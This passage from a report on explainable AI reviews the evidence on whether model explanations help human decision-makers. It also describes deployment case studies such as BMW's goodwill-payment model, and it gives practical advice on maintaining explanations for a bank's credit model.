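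The researchers' own figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it came alone. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they accepted that first one much more often, 63% to 80% of the time. These percentages are rough because GPT-4 made few errors in 20 cases.

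The experiment did not test whether GPT-4's written steps reflected how it actually reached its answer. This may not matter much to a radiologist, since a sound argument about the patient is useful however the model arrived at it. A bank has less freedom, because American law requires it to give the real reasons for a refusal. It could let a language model write a note to help an officer think through an application, but should not copy that note into the refusal letter.

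### What the pooled results show

Individual experiments differ so much that researchers also pool them. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) analysed 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set answers. Across 4,589 participants, people with a model and an explanation did better than people working alone. In the more important comparison, which covered 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who had the model without an explanation. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

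Whether people received feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples made no significant difference across these studies. A bank is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by buying a different kind of explanation. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* also calls the evidence on feature-based explanations inconclusive for tasks such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

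A newer analysis seems more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments on people working with generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

However, in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Likewise, in the invented table of loan decisions, the officers got 76% right with the explanation, while the model alone would have got 80%.

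The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is consistent with Haag's small effect, because most of the comparison is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues present the result as exploratory. The agents may also have made mistakes in reading the papers, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, in addition to an automated audit.

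The same analysis found that paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants. Much of the evidence comes from such workers, including those in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments and many participants in DARPA's user studies. Loan officers may therefore get more out of a model than these studies suggest, although the finding concerns AI help in general, not explanations in particular.

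### When explanations did help

One reason for the mixed results is that many explanations give people information they already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with a model's help. All three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy in detecting deception, but explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. People can already tell a positive review from a negative one, and the explanations added hardly any information about the right answer.

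The paper suggests first testing a few people without explanations, then choosing explanations that cover what they missed. For example, a bank might find that its officers always notice late payments but overlook how much worse these are when combined with high card use. Highlighting late payments would then waste the officers' time, but they would learn something new from a note that the model predicts a 15% risk for late payments alone and 40% for both problems together.

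*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), an experiment with software that recognises activities in videos, found that the quality of explanations could have significant and even opposite effects on people. Explanations that did not accurately describe the system's logic could lead to mistrust, worse performance and poor understanding. This is a good reason to test whether explanations match the system's logic before spending money on a study with people.

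The most encouraging evidence comes from Oregon State University, where researchers changed how people worked with explanations. Their first attempt, an experiment in DARPA's programme, was less successful. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe it in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. 124 people studied an AI agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw a map of which parts of the game most influenced the agent, another saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group with neither. In every group, people's success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next.

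The researchers came to think that people were struggling because they had to invent their own way of using the explanations. They adapted a procedure that the US Army uses to review training exercises. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator describes the setting.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen. In practice, the assessor predicts this before seeing the agent's move.
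4. The assessor describes what did happen.
5. The assessor works out why it happened, using the explanation.
6. The assessor writes down what to learn from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure on experienced players of strategy games who had no background in AI. Everyone could watch the game and see a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the procedure. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group. A larger share of its reports also matched one of the agent's ten known faults, which suggests that its members weren't just complaining more. On average, they were almost six times as likely as the other group to find any particular fault.

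These faults had arisen naturally in the agent, which makes the result more convincing than one based on planted faults. But both groups had explanations, so the experiment shows the value of the procedure, not of the explanations. The researchers also did not test the steps separately. Asking for a prediction first may explain much of the result, as it may in the third apartment experiment, where people estimated prices before they saw the model.

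Seven steps would take too long for a loan officer handling dozens of applications a day, but a validator with a week to examine a model could follow them. For each of 30 past applications, the validator would write down a risk estimate before seeing the model's, then compare the two and use the explanation to account for any difference. With the toy applicant, the validator would find the extra 20 points for having both problems.

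## Putting explanations into use and keeping them right

A method that did well in a study still has to work every day inside the company, on a model that changes, for people who took no part in the study. Many methods never reach daily use. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations are often "generated and discarded" without leading anyone to act.

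### What practitioners report

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, most of them data scientists, for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. The interviewees described explanation as a joint effort in which developers build a model, colleagues who know the subject or the law look for mistakes in it, and other staff use the results. One data scientist in banking found LIME "highly volatile" and SHAP more consistent, though still only an estimate. The same person spent a long time giving auditors and compliance staff charts to show their superiors. Once these colleagues trusted the work, the team had more freedom to choose its models.

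After launch, problems often came from outside the model. One interviewee asked a data scientist to check a model's settings, and the data scientist replied that the previous settings would do. When the results looked wrong, it was hard to tell whether the problem came from the model or its input data. A data engineer at a bank said that rerunning a model on two years of records could take several days.

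For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues, all at Siemens, interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, then matched their needs with published methods at each stage of a model's life. Most research concentrated on evaluating models and on helping data scientists. Some useful methods were not widely used, such as those that trace a prediction back to particular training records and can expose wrong labels. Interviewees wanted help running models, specifically with working out what caused an error, how urgent it was and what to do about it. Only a few published methods addressed that.

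Newer studies mostly agree. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from companies and universities about explaining models that process text for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Eleven said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. Their complaints included slow calculations, unmaintained software libraries and uncertainty about what new regulations required.

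Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only ten because of rigorous research behind it. Moshkovitz's team also used a language model to classify 617 papers from leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users.

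More encouragingly, 26 of the 34 respondents to the same survey said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident about charts they had misread.

Only three of the 34 participants in the newer survey mentioned compliance as a goal, whereas a very large proportion of Hong and colleagues' interviewees did, probably because many of them worked in finance or healthcare. The law is therefore likely to matter more to a bank than the newer survey suggests.

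The problem extends beyond explanations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers, found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but that these still fit poorly with particular products, industries and ways of working.

### Goodwill payments at BMW

The best-documented case comes from BMW and LMU Munich. When a car develops a fault after its warranty has run out, the dealer can ask the manufacturer to pay part of the repair cost as goodwill. Fixed rules settled about half of the 688,879 requests in one dataset, and employees called assessors examined the other 339,391 by hand. Researchers trained a model made up of many small decision trees on past decisions to recommend what share BMW should pay, in steps of 10%. Its recommendations closely matched the assessors' decisions, but BMW was reluctant to use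 a model that its experts could not check.

Before adding explanations, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) asked 36 people who worked on goodwill in one national market which kind would be useful (*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*). Every group approved of every kind, with feature attributions slightly ahead, but the researchers suspect that many respondents did not see the differences between the kinds.

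A second survey showed 23 people concrete examples and produced clearer results. The favourite was a short text that listed the main points for and against paying and compared the model's recommendation with the dealer's request. The researchers had expected staff to prefer rules, like those in the existing system, and managers to want an overview of the whole model. The two inexpensive web surveys showed that both expectations were wrong.

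The system uses Kernel SHAP. With 26 features and 3,000 queries to the model, an explanation took up to 10 GB of memory and about 25 seconds, which is too long for someone waiting at a screen. The team therefore split the work between two programs. One makes the recommendation at once and adds the case to a queue. The other works through the queue and stores the explanations in a database, where assessors and auditors can look them up. The delay does no harm because assessors usually don't open a request right away. Each request needs separate explanations for labour and parts, so 50,000 requests a year would take one machine about 29 days.

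The team also tested the explanations. In a removal test, the model's error rose as they replaced the top-ranked features with random values. They then made small changes to mileage, age and costs in 100 requests. The recommendation almost never changed, and the two most important features changed in at most 4% of requests, but the top five changed in about half. Haas and colleagues judged this stable enough for their purpose, but the changes in the top five are a good reason to show assessors only the top two.

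Staff in every group agreed that the text increased their trust, would make them follow the recommendation and would let them finish faster. These are opinions, and the study did not measure decisions or working time. The paper also describes the system's introduction in that market as a plan. BMW paid for the study and employed two of its five authors.

Willingness to follow the model "because of the explanation" may be a bad sign, because people in other experiments often followed wrong advice. Haas and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest watching for assessors who nearly always accept or nearly always reject the recommendation. Their design also has assessors decide for themselves first and consult the explanation if the model disagrees.

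### Reasons that staff can act on

Accounts from hospitals and lenders are less detailed. The people Hong and colleagues interviewed described what they had to change, but reported no measured effects on patients or loans.

A data scientist working on a model for intensive care learned that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features, and little use for a list of the top ten if it contained things that nobody could change. The doctors always looked at five things, and the team needed several discussions to settle what the screen should show. A physician who worked on a model that predicts deaths described feedback meetings about every three weeks. That team worried less about average accuracy than about "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critically ill patient.

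The head of AI at a bank that lends to businesses said staff needed reasons to give refused customers and wanted to know how to turn a refusal into an approval. According to another interviewee, sales staff are often more curious about a refusal than the customer is. The keenest users of a tool built for applicants may therefore be employees with an interest in approving more loans. If the toy bank gave its sales staff such a tool, it should check whether borrowers who got a loan after coaching default more often than the model predicted.

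A doctoral project at the software company SAP had a similar problem with wording. In DataTalks.Club's interview *Interpretable AI and ML*, Polina Mosolova describes combining a doctorate at the University of Mannheim with building a model to predict which customers would leave. The research divided trust between companies into ability, benevolence and integrity. Neural networks did badly on the data, so Mosolova turned to models made of many decision trees and explained them with SHAP and LIME. The model's intended users wanted more than a score, but "integrity" meant nothing to them as a reason, so Mosolova had to translate the results into terms they could act on. The model went live, although the interview gives no figures for how many customers it helped to keep.

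### The handover, step by step

The company has to name an owner for the explanations before the university team leaves, but Decker and colleagues' interviewees could not agree on who should look after a running model. Some suggested service technicians or operators, while others thought only data scientists could do it. Many data scientists disliked taking responsibility for models they could not test properly.

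At the toy bank, the team that runs the credit model could own the explanations, and the validators could check its work. The owner needs time for the job, a deputy, and the authority to stop refusal letters if the reasons in them are wrong. The bank could test the handover by having the owner reproduce the explanations for 20 past applicants from the written instructions, without help from the student who wrote the code.

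Someone then has to turn "U: +15 points" into a sentence. The bank can keep a table with one row per feature, listing the wording for customers, a fuller version for staff, and whether the customer can change that feature. For high card use, the customer's version might be "You were using most of the credit available on your cards." Loan officers and the legal department should approve the table, because a friendlier phrase can easily describe a factor that the model did not use.

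The explanation must use the same version of the model and the same inputs as the decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant on Monday evening and calculates the reasons overnight. If the applicant pays off a card in between and the program fetches the new balance, the explanation will describe a case that the bank never decided. Saving the inputs with the decision prevents this. The bank also needs a rule for when the calculation fails, such as holding the letter until a person has checked the reasons.

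Explanations need rechecking after every retraining, because retraining can make old wording false. Suppose the toy bank retrains its model, and the predicted risk for late payments alone rises from 15% to 22% while the other three rows stay the same. The applicant with both problems still has a 40% risk and is still refused. Late payments still rank above card use, with Shapley values of 23.5 and 11.5 points instead of 20 and 15. A check of the risk, the decision and the ranking would find nothing wrong. But the bank can no longer write that it would have granted the loan if card use had been low, because the risk would then be 22%, which is above its 20% limit.

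The owner should therefore keep a fixed set of test applicants, chosen with experienced loan officers, and run the old and new models on all of them. The owner should also check each statement that could appear in a letter, in this case by removing the high card use and querying the new model. The owner needs to repeat these tests when the bank changes its limit or updates the explanation software.

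Between retrainings, the model's owner can count how often each reason is the main one for a refusal. If card use was the main reason for 30% of refusals in March and 50% in April, the customers, the data feed or the bank's own processes have changed. Decker and colleagues cite research that uses such shifts as an early warning that a model is getting worse. Such a warning is particularly useful in lending, where the bank may wait two years to learn who defaults.

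**Records.** For each decision, the bank should save enough to reconstruct what happened:

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version, inputs, predicted risk and the limit in force | Repeating the calculation if the applicant complains |
| Explanation method and settings, such as the starting borrower for Shapley values | Telling a change in the model from a change in the method |
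| The exact text, who received it and when | Finding everyone who needs a corrected letter |
| Whether staff opened the explanation, and their decision before and after | Seeing whether anyone uses it, and whether they also follow bad advice |

These records contain personal data, so the bank also needs to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

### Advice from the Vector Institute

The Vector Institute's 2025 white paper discusses many of the same issues for companies in general. Ramachandram and colleagues drew on projects in finance, healthcare, telecommunications, infrastructure, education and human resources, with participants from across Canada's AI industry. Their evidence consists of observations from these projects, and they do not name the organisations, say how many had each experience or report measured outcomes.

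According to the white paper, teams that set their goals for explanation early did better, and those that added explanations late often faced costly changes. In fraud detection and credit scoring, SHAP often gave unstable results on complex or unbalanced data. Explainable boosting machines were more stable and easier for non-technical staff to understand, but they sometimes missed more rare events. For language models, including one that wrote replies for a banking chatbot, available tools gave only partial insight. Communication and early involvement of experts often mattered more to a project's success than technique.

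Other sources support several of these lessons. Hong and colleagues' interviewees also wanted experts involved from the start, and FinRegLab found large differences between explanation methods when it tested credit tools. The claim about cost has less support because the white paper gives no budgets for early or late projects.

Ramachandram and colleagues also make recommendations that go beyond their cases. They advise companies to calculate common explanations in advance, prepare a simpler substitute for when the calculation fails, and set quality thresholds that trigger an alert. They also propose a standard twelve-item record for each system, covering why the system needs explanations and for whom, the design of the model, the explanation method, technical and user tests, the live set-up, quality checks, legal compliance, risks, maintenance and known limitations. The toy bank would do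 well to keep this alongside its record of individual decisions, so that a validator who joined three years later could learn why the team chose its method.

The white paper's roadmap for companies starts with training, guided pilot projects and sessions where staff share what they have learned. Technical groups then work on harder problems such as language models, while workshops prepare managers to oversee the results. Finally, employees who know the subject train others. The order is sensible, but the white paper does not compare companies that followed it with those that did not. A small bank with one credit model could skip most of the programme and spend the money on employing someone to be responsible for the model.

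### How handovers fail

The most obvious risk is that one student builds everything alone. Mosolova managed the SAP project without a dedicated company supervisor, though colleagues there helped a lot. Mosolova had to learn a lot to put the model into use, but this work got only a brief mention at the defence and no chapter in the dissertation. The knowledge stayed at SAP because Mosolova took a job there. If a student leaves, a successor who reads the dissertation may learn the theory but not how to restart the software. A company can avoid this by requiring operating instructions in the contract and having the system's owner run it for a few months while the student is still available.

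Code can also stop working when nobody changes it, because the libraries it depends on may not work with newer software, as Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found. Freezing every library version keeps the results the same, but it also keeps any security holes. Simple methods have an advantage here that accuracy tables do not show. For example, the toy bank can check its advice about card use with one extra query to the model and no explanation library.

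Replacing a model can make a good explanation system useless. Shortcuts for calculating SHAP on trees, for example, do not work on a neural network. Kernel SHAP works on any model, but how long it takes depends on the model's speed. If the new model took a tenth of a second per query, BMW's 3,000 queries would take five minutes. Methods that read internal activity, such as the monitoring at Barclays, need new probes or autoencoders because the old ones were built for the old model's weights. The team choosing the new model should include the work of explaining it in the comparison, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify rebuilding the explanation system.

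The hardest failure to notice is an explanation that the company keeps for compliance but nobody reads. A few of Hong and colleagues' interviewees said that including an explanation could matter mainly as a sign of "due diligence", whatever it contained. An unread explanation can do harm, because colleagues may assume that someone has checked the model. The bank can check its records to see whether loan officers open the explanations and ever change a decision afterwards. The owner could also put a few plainly wrong explanations into training cases and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bank should ask the officers what they need, and remove the explanations from their screens if they need nothing. It must still send reasons to refused applicants, but it can phone some of them and ask what they think they would have to change to get the loan.
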